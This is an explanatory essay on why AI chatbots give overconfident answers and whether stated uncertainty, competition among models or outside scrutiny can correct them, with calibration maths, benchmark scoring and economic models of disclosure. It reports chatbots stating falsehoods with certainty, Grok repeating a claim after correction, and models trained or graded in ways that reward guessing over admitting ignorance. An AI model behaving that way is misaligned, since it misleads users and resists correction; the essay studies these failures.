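# Can stated uncertainty, competition among models and open scrutiny correct overconfident AI answers?

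## Overconfident answers and the three proposed remedies

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok run on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict what text is likely to come next. They answer questions in fluent, assured prose that often sounds the same whether the answer is right or wrong. On 8 March 2026 an account on the social network X posted a video of a burning building and claimed that it showed firefighting in Tel Aviv after an Iranian missile attack. Users asked about the clip on X, where Grok, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly. According to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, Grok answered that the video "captures firefighters tackling a major blaze in a Tel Aviv building" and fitted reports of missile debris. The building was in fact near Glasgow Central Station. Full Fact, a British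 fact-checking charity, matched the clip to footage that the BBC had also used (*Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv*, 2026).

People who worry about overconfident AI answers commonly propose three remedies. The system could show how uncertain its answers are. Rival models could compete for users, or users could see the models' conflicting answers side by side. Or people independent of the maker could check the answers and publish what they find. Each remedy seems sensible but works only if several separate steps succeed one after another.

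### Wrong, overconfident and invented answers

The word "hallucination" covers faults that need different remedies. One is simply a wrong answer. Another is overconfidence, where the stated or implied confidence exceeds the rate at which the answers are right. A model that attaches 60% confidence to each of its answers and gets four in ten wrong makes many mistakes, but it does not mislead readers about how many to expect. A third fault is invention, where the model produces a source, date or event that does not exist.

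An answer can be overconfident without containing anything invented. The National Catholic Register reported that in October 2025 a chatbot told a user that "Pope Leo XIV does not exist" and that Francis was still pope. Francis had been pope until that April, so the chatbot's information was out of date. The fault was its certainty, and it went on to suggest that anyone who had mentioned Leo was joking or misinformed. Grok came closer to invention with the footage of the Glasgow fire, which it later described as showing a residential fire in Tel Aviv in 2024.

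In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) propose reserving "hallucination" for confident errors, so that a suitably hedged error counts as a hypothesis for the user to consider. This definition emphasizes what the user learns about the risk of error. It is a little too generous to hedging, because a made-up citation preceded by "I think" is still made up, and someone still has to look for it.

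Most chatbot answers carry no percentage, so researchers often have to infer confidence from the wording, including from a lack of hedging. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted models to include a phrase of certainty or doubt in each answer, then examined the most strongly worded answers, such as those with "I am 100% sure it is". For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about 15% of those answers were wrong across five languages. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, cite a Columbia Journalism Review test that gave chatbots a passage from a news article and asked for the article's headline, publisher and date. ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. One suspected cause of such overconfidence is that training rewards guessing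 more than admitting ignorance.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, and gets 70 right. Its confidence is 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy. A model is calibrated when the two match at every confidence level, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, for example.

Now suppose the same model states 70% confidence in every answer. Its calibration is perfect, but a user can't tell from its confidence which 30 of the 100 answers to doubt. The model lacks discrimination, which means being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

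*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the following definitions. C is the stated confidence, and Z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence is perfectly calibrated when Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C. The expected calibration error is the average absolute difference between Pr(Z = 1 | C) and C. Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The Brier score is the average of (C − Z)², so lower is better, and it reflects both calibration and discrimination.

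Here are four ways in which a model could attach confidence to the same 100 answers, 70 of them right.

| Confidence stated | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 20 points | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% every time | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 99% on every right answer, 95% on every wrong one | 29 points | 1.00 | 0.27 |

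The last column follows from the Murphy decomposition, which expresses the Brier score as a term that depends only on how many answers are right, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for "resolution" (how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from the overall average). With 70% right, the first term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A model that always states 90% has a miscalibration penalty of 0.04. The model that divides its answers into a safer and a shakier half has a resolution credit of 0.04.

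The model in the bottom row has the worst Brier score, yet its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses a similar pair of toy cases to argue that a model can have accurate confidence figures without separating right answers from wrong ones, and vice versa. The bottom-row model is also easier to repair, because a developer with a record of its past answers could convert "99%" and "95%" into accurate figures. No conversion helps the model that states 70% every time, because its confidence is the same for every answer.

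The difference also appears in real measurements. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's stated confidence with a signal from its internal states and a measure of consensus in its behaviour. The calibration errors were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, too close to tell apart statistically, but the consensus measure had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. Each pooled calibration figure rests on a different set of questions, which weakens the calibration comparison. Still, a ranking by calibration error alone would have missed the difference in resolution.

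Yona and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how many correct answers a model with weak discrimination must withhold to reduce its errors. Their simulated model is well calibrated, gets a quarter of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining (declining to answer) whenever its confidence is low, it must also withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 that share is still about 28%, and it falls below 5% only from about 0.95. The published results they review for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They therefore favour hedged answers over abstention, because users still receive the correct answers. Users must then judge for themselves which hedged answers are correct.

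### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards an AI system, which people report in questionnaires, while reliance is the act of going along with its answers. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that either can occur without the other. People may warm to a system because it agrees with them, without having assessed its advice, and people who distrust a system may have to use it anyway.

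Overreliance means accepting wrong AI answers, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces both concepts to Parasuraman and Riley, who called them misuse and disuse in a 1997 typology for automation.

These errors are hard to count because a person who ends up agreeing with a correct AI answer may have recognised it as correct or may have already held that view. Most researchers therefore ask people for their own answer, show them the AI's advice, and let them revise. Raees and Papangelis found this sequence in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. It lets researchers measure how often people who began wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who began right reject wrong advice. Overall accuracy can hide both rates, because someone who accepts every answer from a highly accurate system will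 score well without showing any ability to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

Making people more suspicious of AI in general is therefore no cure. In the earlier example of 100 answers, a user who accepts all of them accepts 30 errors. If fear leads that user to accept only a random half, overreliance falls to 15 accepted errors, but underreliance rises from zero to 35 rejected correct answers. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) makes the same objection in general terms, because lower trust reduces the chance of overtrust but also reduces reliance overall.

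Trust calibration is more selective, with people relying on the AI more when it is more likely to be right and less when it is less likely. If a user of the model in the third row of the table accepts only the answers marked 90%, they accept 5 wrong answers and reject 25 correct ones. Both numbers are lower than for the user who accepts half at random. A standing notice under every chat that the system can make mistakes cannot produce this result by itself, because it is the same for right and wrong answers. It might still prompt people to look for other signs of error.

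### What each remedy needs

**Disclosure.** The model must be able to estimate how likely its answer is to be wrong and must state that estimate faithfully. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared the confidence that models stated with confidence calculated from the probabilities they assigned to their own output. Stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.60, not far above chance, while calculated confidence had 0.63 to 0.75. So the stated confidence left out some usable information about the models' uncertainty. It was also less well calibrated, but that comparison favored calculated confidence, which the researchers had already adjusted for calibration.

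Yona and colleagues define faithfulness as agreement between a model's words and its internal state, where "I am confident" means roughly that the model would give the same answer if asked again. Faithful wording therefore cannot reveal an error that the model would repeat every time, because the model would still be faithful in saying it was confident.

The remaining conditions are that the user notices the signal, understands it and acts on it. Users can't notice a signal that isn't there, and Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on answers with no marker of confidence even more than on emphatic ones. Expressions of uncertainty are unclear even between humans. Ulmer and colleagues review studies in which people used the word "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. To act on the signal, the user needs time and an alternative to the AI's answer, such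 as a source to consult or a colleague to ask. If each of the five conditions held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together about a third of the time.

Competition among models can correct an overconfident answer only if the models make different mistakes. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) organised a large test of AI assistants on news questions. The Jakarta Post's *AI not a reliable source of news, EU media study says* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as pope after his death, in answers to broadcasters in Finland and the Netherlands. Comparing the three answers would have reassured a user that Francis was still pope.

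Disagreement among models is more useful, but it does not supply the right answer. In an August analysis, Full Fact (2026) reported that Grok and ChatGPT both placed the Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly called the clip an old video. Someone who saw all the replies would have had reason to doubt them, but none of them mentioned Glasgow.

Competition also works only if whoever picks the winner rewards accuracy. In a market, customers choose, and they may care more about speed, price or a decisive tone, and often never learn that an answer was wrong. In a debate, where two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a judge chooses and has to favour the sounder case over the more persuasive one. If those choosing prefer decisiveness, competition pushes companies towards more overconfidence.

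**Open scrutiny** works only if the claim is checkable and the checker can see it. Grok's reply about the fire met both requirements, because the street exists and the reply was public. A wrong answer about someone's medication in a private chat may meet neither. Someone also has to do the checking, which can take many people. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) drew on 22 public service media organisations in 18 countries. The EBU and its members want such monitoring to continue, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

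Finally, the correction has to reach the people who saw the error, or put enough pressure on the maker to change the product. Grok apologised for misidentifying the Glasgow video, but it also attributed a genuine video of fires along a Tehran boulevard to a 2017 wildfire in California. Users attached correction notes, and X's head of product publicly told the chatbot to revise its answer, but RTÉ documented that it repeated the claim.

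No single kind of evidence covers a whole chain of these conditions. Theory can establish when honesty or accuracy is rewarded under stated assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold in the market. Measurements of models show how good the confidence signal is, but don't include users. Experiments can show that a signal changes what people do, though 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices and 7 used simulated AI. Surveys record what people report about their trust and habits, which may differ from what they do. Market records show trends without isolating causes. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* found that chatbots declined 31% of its test questions in August 2024 and none a year later, while false answers rose to 35%. But chatbots adopted live web search in the same period, so the figures can't show what competition contributed.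 Documented corrections prove that particular errors came to light, but they give no error rate for ordinary questions because fact-checkers start from false claims already in circulation.

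## When theory says admitting uncertainty pays

AI developers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. For example, a model asked for a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point if it guesses a date at random, and no chance if it says "I don't know".

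Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that guessing has a higher expected score than declining on every question where wrong answers and "I don't know" both score zero, because any answer with some chance of being right has an expected score above zero. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a search sometimes finds nothing useful. The proof is only a few lines long, so much of the paper's force comes from its survey of ten prominent benchmarks. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its rubric an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a passable answer that contains invented facts.

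OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The older o4-mini scores two percentage points higher than the newer model on accuracy alone. But when it answers, it is right only 24% of the time, compared with 46% for the newer model. Deducting just 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse their ranking.

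Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reran this comparison in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed successor to the 2025 paper, and found the same pattern with somewhat different figures. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. When the researchers told it to make its best guess because only right answers would earn credit, it declined only 1.5%. Its right answers rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its wrong answers rose to 76.7%. For every 100 questions, the extra guessing produced about 6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and the comparison makes the company's newer model look better, but the case against grading only on right answers doesn't depend on which model comes out ahead.

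Better models won't make the problem disappear, because some facts are too rare to learn. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict that text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The calculation builds on Alan Turing's method, which uses the share of items seen only once to estimate how much a sample has missed. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but under right-or-wrong grading it would give up a chance at a point each time it declined.

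### A penalty for wrong answers

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × L.

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). An examiner who wants answers only when confidence is above a threshold t can set L to t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 60% sure would then average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should decline. It should answer if the threshold is below 0.6.

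| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering when 60% sure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

The American SAT once used penalties of this kind, as have several Indian entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues add two proposals: stating the penalty in the question itself, and including it in established benchmarks, since developers can ignore a specialist test of hallucination. When the penalty is stated, a single model can do well under any penalty by adjusting how readily it answers. Without that information, a model that answers less readily scores better under some penalties, and one that answers more readily scores better under others.

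The 2026 paper tested whether this would change which methods developers have reason to adopt. The researchers applied a simple safeguard to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined if they didn't. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61% for Gemini and from 49% to 36% for Grok. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated that errors carried the equivalent of a one-point penalty, the safeguard raised every model's score. Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30.

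At the higher penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. A model can use a stated penalty to decide when to answer only if it can also estimate its chance of being right, and these models overestimated theirs.

Someone must also choose a threshold to suit the question, since a wrong expansion of an acronym does little harm but a wrong load limit for a lift could kill people. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify a threshold, so a model that behaves well under stated penalties may still guess in ordinary use.

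### Scoring a stated probability

If a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, the user gets either an answer or nothing. To give a hedged answer instead, the model has to state a probability, and the scoring has to reward it for stating that probability honestly.

The Brier score, with its squared difference between confidence and outcome, does this when it is charged as a loss. Suppose the true chance of being right is 60%. If the model reports 60%, its expected loss is

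0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0.6)² = 0.24.

If it reports 95%, its expected loss is

0.6 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.4 × (0.95)² = 0.3625.

The exaggeration makes the loss smaller in the six cases out of ten where the answer is right, but much larger in the other four. In general, a model that reports q when the true chance is p has an expected loss of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term reflects how uncertain the answer is, and the report can't change it. The second term is zero only when q equals p. Scoring rules like this one, under which forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, are called proper scoring rules.

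Not every sensible-looking score is proper. Suppose the examiner set the penalty as the plain difference instead of its square. A model with a 60% chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.48 if it reported 60%, but only 0.40 if it reported 100%. It would minimize its expected penalty by claiming certainty about any answer more likely than not to be right.

### Training models on the Brier score

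Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each answer and becomes more likely to produce the kind that earned high rewards. In maths and similar subjects, the reward is often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so training rewards guessing, as the final evaluation does.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked a model to give an answer and a confidence figure, and subtracted the Brier loss from the usual reward. The model does best by choosing its most probable answer and reporting the true probability. Damani and colleagues prove that it can't do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, even though that avoids the Brier loss altogether. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with a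 60% chance of being right therefore earns 0.36 on average, while the deliberately wrong one earns 0.

This result would not hold with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. For an honest model with a 60% chance of being right, the expected penalty is about 0.67, which exceeds the expected correctness reward of 0.6. The deliberately wrong answer would then be the better choice. The result also depends on the correctness reward. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) includes, for comparison, a model trained on the Brier score alone. That reward is highest whenever the stated uncertainty matches the outcome, even if every answer is wrong.

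Damani and colleagues tested their reward by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from some questions so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

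| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 53 points | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 points | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 points | 0.50 |
| Same reward minus Brier loss | 62.1% | 3 points | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 points | 0.68 |

The middle row is almost exactly what a model would get by always claiming 100% confidence. Calibration error on HotpotQA fell only because the model got more answers right. On the other sets, where accuracy barely changed, the right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse. This is better evidence for the guessing argument than the survey of benchmarks, because the researchers varied the reward and kept the starting model the same.

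Subtracting the Brier loss almost removed the calibration error on HotpotQA, with little loss of accuracy. In a separate experiment with maths problems, the calibration error fell from 26 points to 10. Calibration also improved greatly on unfamiliar kinds of question, but the remaining average error of 21 points would still mislead a user badly. Discrimination improved less than calibration. An AUROC of 0.69 is slightly below the 0.71 in the simulation by Yona and colleagues, where the model had to withhold about half of its correct answers to cut its error rate to 5%.

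A second model, trained only to estimate whether the first one's answers were right, did nearly as well on HotpotQA, with a calibration error of 7 points. On the other datasets it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.58. So building confidence estimates into the answering model helps mainly because they carry over better to new questions, though Damani and colleagues can only suggest why. They also had to use questions whose answers a program could mark, and much of what people ask chatbots, such as whether to take a job or how to read a symptom, has no answer key.

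Later work has built on this method. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that right-or-wrong rewards can also lead a model to put most of its probability on a single answer. The safeguard described earlier, asking the model twice and comparing the answers, will then catch fewer errors.

### When silence counts as bad news

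A company with a well-calibrated model could still withhold the model's confidence figures. Economists have studied a similar choice among sellers who know about defects in their products. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that such sellers may disclose even unflattering information when no law requires it.

Suppose used cars are worth £1,000, £2,000, £3,000, £4,000 or £5,000, in equal numbers, and only the sellers know which is which. If every seller stays silent, buyers will pay the average, £3,000. Sellers of £4,000 and £5,000 cars can get more by proving what their cars are worth, so they do. The cars left without proof are now worth £2,000 on average, so owners of £3,000 cars gain by disclosing as well. That lowers the average to £1,500, so owners of £2,000 cars disclose too. Only the £1,000 cars are then left, and buyers rightly assume that a silent seller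 has one. Economists call this process unravelling.

It depends on several premises:

- Sellers know the quality of what they sell.
- They want buyers to think that the quality is high.
- Disclosure costs them little or nothing.
- Buyers can verify what a seller discloses.
- Buyers know that the seller has the information, notice when it is missing, and assume the worst.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on what they had learned. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the unravelling stopped partway. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and those who expected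 receivers to be less suspicious withheld more.

In the car example, suppose buyers pay £2,500 for a car whose seller says nothing. Owners of the £1,000 and £2,000 cars then have no reason to disclose their cars' value, and buyers overpay by £1,000 on average. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what a seller's silence means.

For an AI answer, the "quality" that matters to the user is the chance that the answer is right. Providers want users to think that chance is high, but the assumption that providers know it is only partly true. Models' internal probabilities carry some information about which answers are wrong, but far from all of it, and a provider may know a model's overall error rate without knowing which answers are wrong. Displaying a confidence figure takes almost no computing, but admitting doubt may lower benchmark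 scores and perhaps drive away customers.

A buyer can have a mechanic inspect a car, but a user can't tell whether "95% sure" was honest by checking one AI answer, because even a perfectly calibrated model gets one in 20 of those answers wrong. Finding 40 errors in a hundred such answers would expose the exaggeration, but few users keep that kind of record. Independent testers can keep one, so the argument applies better to a model's published error rate, which outsiders can try to reproduce, than to the confidence attached to a single reply.

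The premise about silence looks weakest. Most chatbots have no fixed place for a confidence figure, so an answer without one doesn't look incomplete, and users may take the lack of stated doubt as a sign of confidence. A rival product that displayed confidence figures might make their absence more noticeable. But users also often lack the feedback that made receivers more sceptical in the laboratory. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for an obscure date, gets a plausible one and never looks it up learns nothing about how much to trust the next answer.

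## When theory says competition makes advisers accurate

A user who never looks up a date might still learn it was wrong if a rival chatbot gave a different one. The hope that rivals will expose each other's errors is much older than AI. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that silencing an opinion harms everyone. If the opinion is right, people lose the chance to give up an error, and if it is wrong, they lose the clearer grasp of the truth that comes from seeing it challenged. Later writers called this the marketplace of ideas. In their slides *Competition in persuasion*, the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica say the same belief underlies First Amendment law, media ownership rules and courts in which opposing lawyers argue the case.

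Open debate can correct an error only if someone holds the correct view and has a reason to voice it. The audience must hear that view, be able to recognise the better argument, and care more about being right than about hearing what it likes. Mill did not think correction happened automatically, and he called the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution a pleasant falsehood. Economists have since used models to show which of these conditions matter most.

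### Advisers with opposed interests

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies advisers who try to influence a decision by providing information that the decision maker can verify. For example, a council might be deciding whether to build a road that a developer wants and a residents' group opposes. The developer and the residents have read the same file of traffic counts and noise measurements. Every fact in the file makes the road look either better or worse, so one of them has a reason to show it to the council. The council doesn't need to know what to ask for, or to be suspicious when one side leaves something out.

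Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition can reduce or even remove the decision maker's need for knowledge and strategic skill when the advisers' interests are opposed enough. Without that opposition, competition generally doesn't protect a naive or poorly informed decision maker. A sophisticated and well-informed one may not need competition, because being suspicious of silence can be enough to make a single adviser disclose the facts, as with the used-car sellers.

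Chatbot makers have opposing interests in which product users choose, so each has a reason to publicise the others' mistakes. But none of them gains by telling users that every chatbot is unreliable on a certain kind of question. This kind of competition is therefore least likely to reveal the weaknesses that all chatbots share.

### Evidence designed to persuade

In another family of models, called Bayesian persuasion, advisers choose what evidence to produce, and the decision maker knows how they produced it. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives a courtroom example. A judge initially believes the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and acquits if guilt and innocence seem equally likely. The judge earns 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor earns points only from convictions and the defence lawyer only from acquittals,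 though each earns more if that verdict is correct.

If the defence lawyer ignores the prosecutor, the defence's best plan is to produce evidence that clears every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. Guilt and innocence are then equally likely among those cleared, so the judge acquits them all. A prosecutor who ignores the defence lawyer produces no evidence, because the judge would convict anyway. The judge hears both sides and averages 5/3 points, the same score as convicting everyone without evidence would give.

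Once the prosecutor takes the defence lawyer's plan into account, the prosecutor does better by producing further evidence that separates the guilty from the innocent among those cleared. The judge then gets every verdict right and averages 2 points. So hearing several biased advisers may add nothing if each prepares its message as though it were the only one.

The prosecutor can upset the defence lawyer's plan because an adviser can add to what others reveal but can't take it away. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) analyses advisers who can produce any evidence they like at no cost. It finds that increasing competition by ending collusion, adding advisers or making their interests less aligned doesn't make the set of possible outcomes less informative overall. The decision maker can still end up worse off, because the advisers may settle on revealing different, less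 useful facts. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) reaches a similar result for advisers who see their evidence privately, as long as others can verify what they report.

Competition is less certain to help when advisers have a narrower choice of evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) call its effect "ambiguous in general" and show that it depends on what evidence each adviser can produce. A chatbot maker knows far more about its own model's errors than about its rivals', so it may be unable to supply the evidence that they leave out.

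Competition can help even when advisers have evidence only about their own proposals. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020) models advisers who compete for a client by disclosing the quality of their proposals. Each adviser discloses more as the number of rivals grows, and disclosure becomes full in the limit of infinitely many rivals. The general idea also has some laboratory support. In *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021), two competing senders who took turns revealing information publicly revealed more in total than a single sender did.

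### A market of misaligned AI models

Collina and colleagues apply these ideas to AI companies. They ask whether a user could do as well with several models, each built to serve somebody else's aims, as with one model that shared the user's aims perfectly. Their game runs as follows:

1. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its model will reply at every point in any conversation. This represents training a model and releasing it.
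2. The user learns these rules and decides how to question the models.
3. A particular case comes up. The user knows some facts about it and the models know others.
4. The user talks to the models, forms a belief and acts. Everyone's payoff depends on the user's action and on the true state of the world.

The main condition concerns the payoffs. Write u(a, y) for the user's payoff from action a when the truth is y, and Uᵢ(a, y) for provider i's. There must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

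|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

Some weighted average of the providers' aims must come within ε of the user's aims, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which action is best. No single provider's aims have to be close to the user's. The user doesn't need to know the weights, because they appear only in the proof.

In their example, a doctor consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each model's objective gives better treatments higher scores but adds 0.3 points to its sponsor's drug. With three companies, averaging the objectives adds 0.1 points to every drug, so the average ranks the drugs as the doctor would. This requires all the relevant companies to take part and every option to be one of their drugs. If the best treatment is no drug, the average is still biased towards prescribing by 0.1 points.

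The proof starts from an equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing its rule alone. It assumes that any one provider could give the user the best possible advice by switching to the rule of a perfectly aligned model. No provider would gain from that switch, so the weighted average of the providers' payoffs would be no higher with the aligned model's advice. That average is within ε of the user's payoff both before and after the switch, so the user's payoff in equilibrium is at most 2ε lower than with the aligned model.

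The paper's three main results all use this condition, but they assume different things about the user.

| What the user does | What else must hold | The user's payoff in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Consults all the models, draws the right conclusions and takes the best action | A perfectly aligned model could teach the user which action is best | Within 2ε of the payoff with an aligned model |
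| Honestly reports the estimated value of each action at every turn, then usually but not always picks the better one | The user's information and the models' information largely overlap | Near the best possible, less allowances for mismatch, estimation error and imperfect choice |
| Evaluates all the models, then uses only the one with the highest average payoff | Nothing more | Within 2ε of the payoff with an aligned model |

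The user in the middle row seems most like a real person, but the guarantee for that user requires extremely long conversations. With two possible actions and a 10% chance of failure, the paper's formula gives about 60 trillion rounds to bring the main estimation error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a worst-case figure, and real conversations may converge much sooner, but the guarantee is useless for any conversation a person could finish.

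The user in the bottom row is closer to an employer who tests several products and signs a contract with one. This user talks to only one model but still benefits from the others, because the chosen provider must serve the user well or lose the contract. This works only if the evaluation measures how well the user's decisions turn out, not how much the user likes the answers. Collina and colleagues acknowledge assuming that users interpret and use the models optimally and that providers find the equilibrium of a very complex game.

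Their experiments mostly test whether a weighted average of biased models can come close to a user's aims. In one, GPT-4.1-mini scored 1,000 ethical scenarios while playing an ordinary person with common sense, and these scores represented the user's aims. The same model then scored the scenarios again under 100 reworded versions of the instructions. The best weighted combination had about 52% less squared error than the best single version. When the target was average human ratings of films, the reduction was about 75%. A simple average did worse than the best single version on films, so averaging many models' answers equally is not a substitute for finding the right weights.

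The researchers also computed equilibria for small artificial markets of up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theory guaranteed and usually better, and in most cases adding a second provider produced much of the gain. These results support the mathematics, but differences between reworded prompts poorly represent differences between companies, because rewording shifts a model's judgements in many directions, while commercial pressure may push every company in the same one.

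### Many users with different aims

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to a market with many users, who may have different needs. It compares providers that can use a different conversation rule for each user with providers that must offer everyone the same rule.

When models are personalised, a version of the earlier condition is enough to ensure that every user does nearly as well as with an aligned model, in every equilibrium. Each provider's payoff must split into a separate part for each user, and a weighted combination of the providers' parts for a given user must come close to that user's aims. If one user were getting poor advice, some provider would gain by improving the advice to that user alone.

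Under the same condition, everyone can remain uninformed when each provider offers a single public model. In the paper's example, two users want to learn a fact that two providers know. Each provider would like to inform one of the users but cares more about keeping the other uninformed. Anything a public model reveals reaches both users, so each provider prefers to reveal nothing, and neither can gain by revealing the fact first. To rule this out, Collina and colleagues need a stronger condition, that each provider's payoff is individually close to a weighted combination of the users' payoffs, along with further assumptions about the conversation.

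They tested both conditions on American opinion surveys, using demographic groups as the users and language models' answers as the providers' aims. The fitting error was roughly 30 to 40% larger for the stronger condition than for the weaker one. Among political groups, the models' combined answers fitted very conservative respondents worst.

The guarantees in this extension compare the user's payoff with what an aligned provider could offer using only the information that all the relevant providers share. This limits their usefulness for factual questions. If only one company's model has learned that a pope has died, the theorem doesn't ensure that its users will hear about it.

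### A bias towards certainty

Neither paper deals with overconfidence, but the condition on payoffs suggests when competition would correct it. This is an inference from Collina and colleagues' model, not a result they prove. Payoffs in the model depend only on the user's action and the truth, so a provider can't benefit simply from sounding sure. It can benefit when the user acts on the answer instead of checking it, which is presumably why it would want to sound sure.

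Suppose the user gets 1 point for acting on a right answer, 0 for acting on a wrong one and 0.7 for checking first, whether or not the answer is right. The user should then act only if the answer has more than a 70% chance of being right. For half of the questions, the answer is 90% likely to be right, and for the other half it is 60% likely. The models can tell which half a question belongs to, but the user can't.

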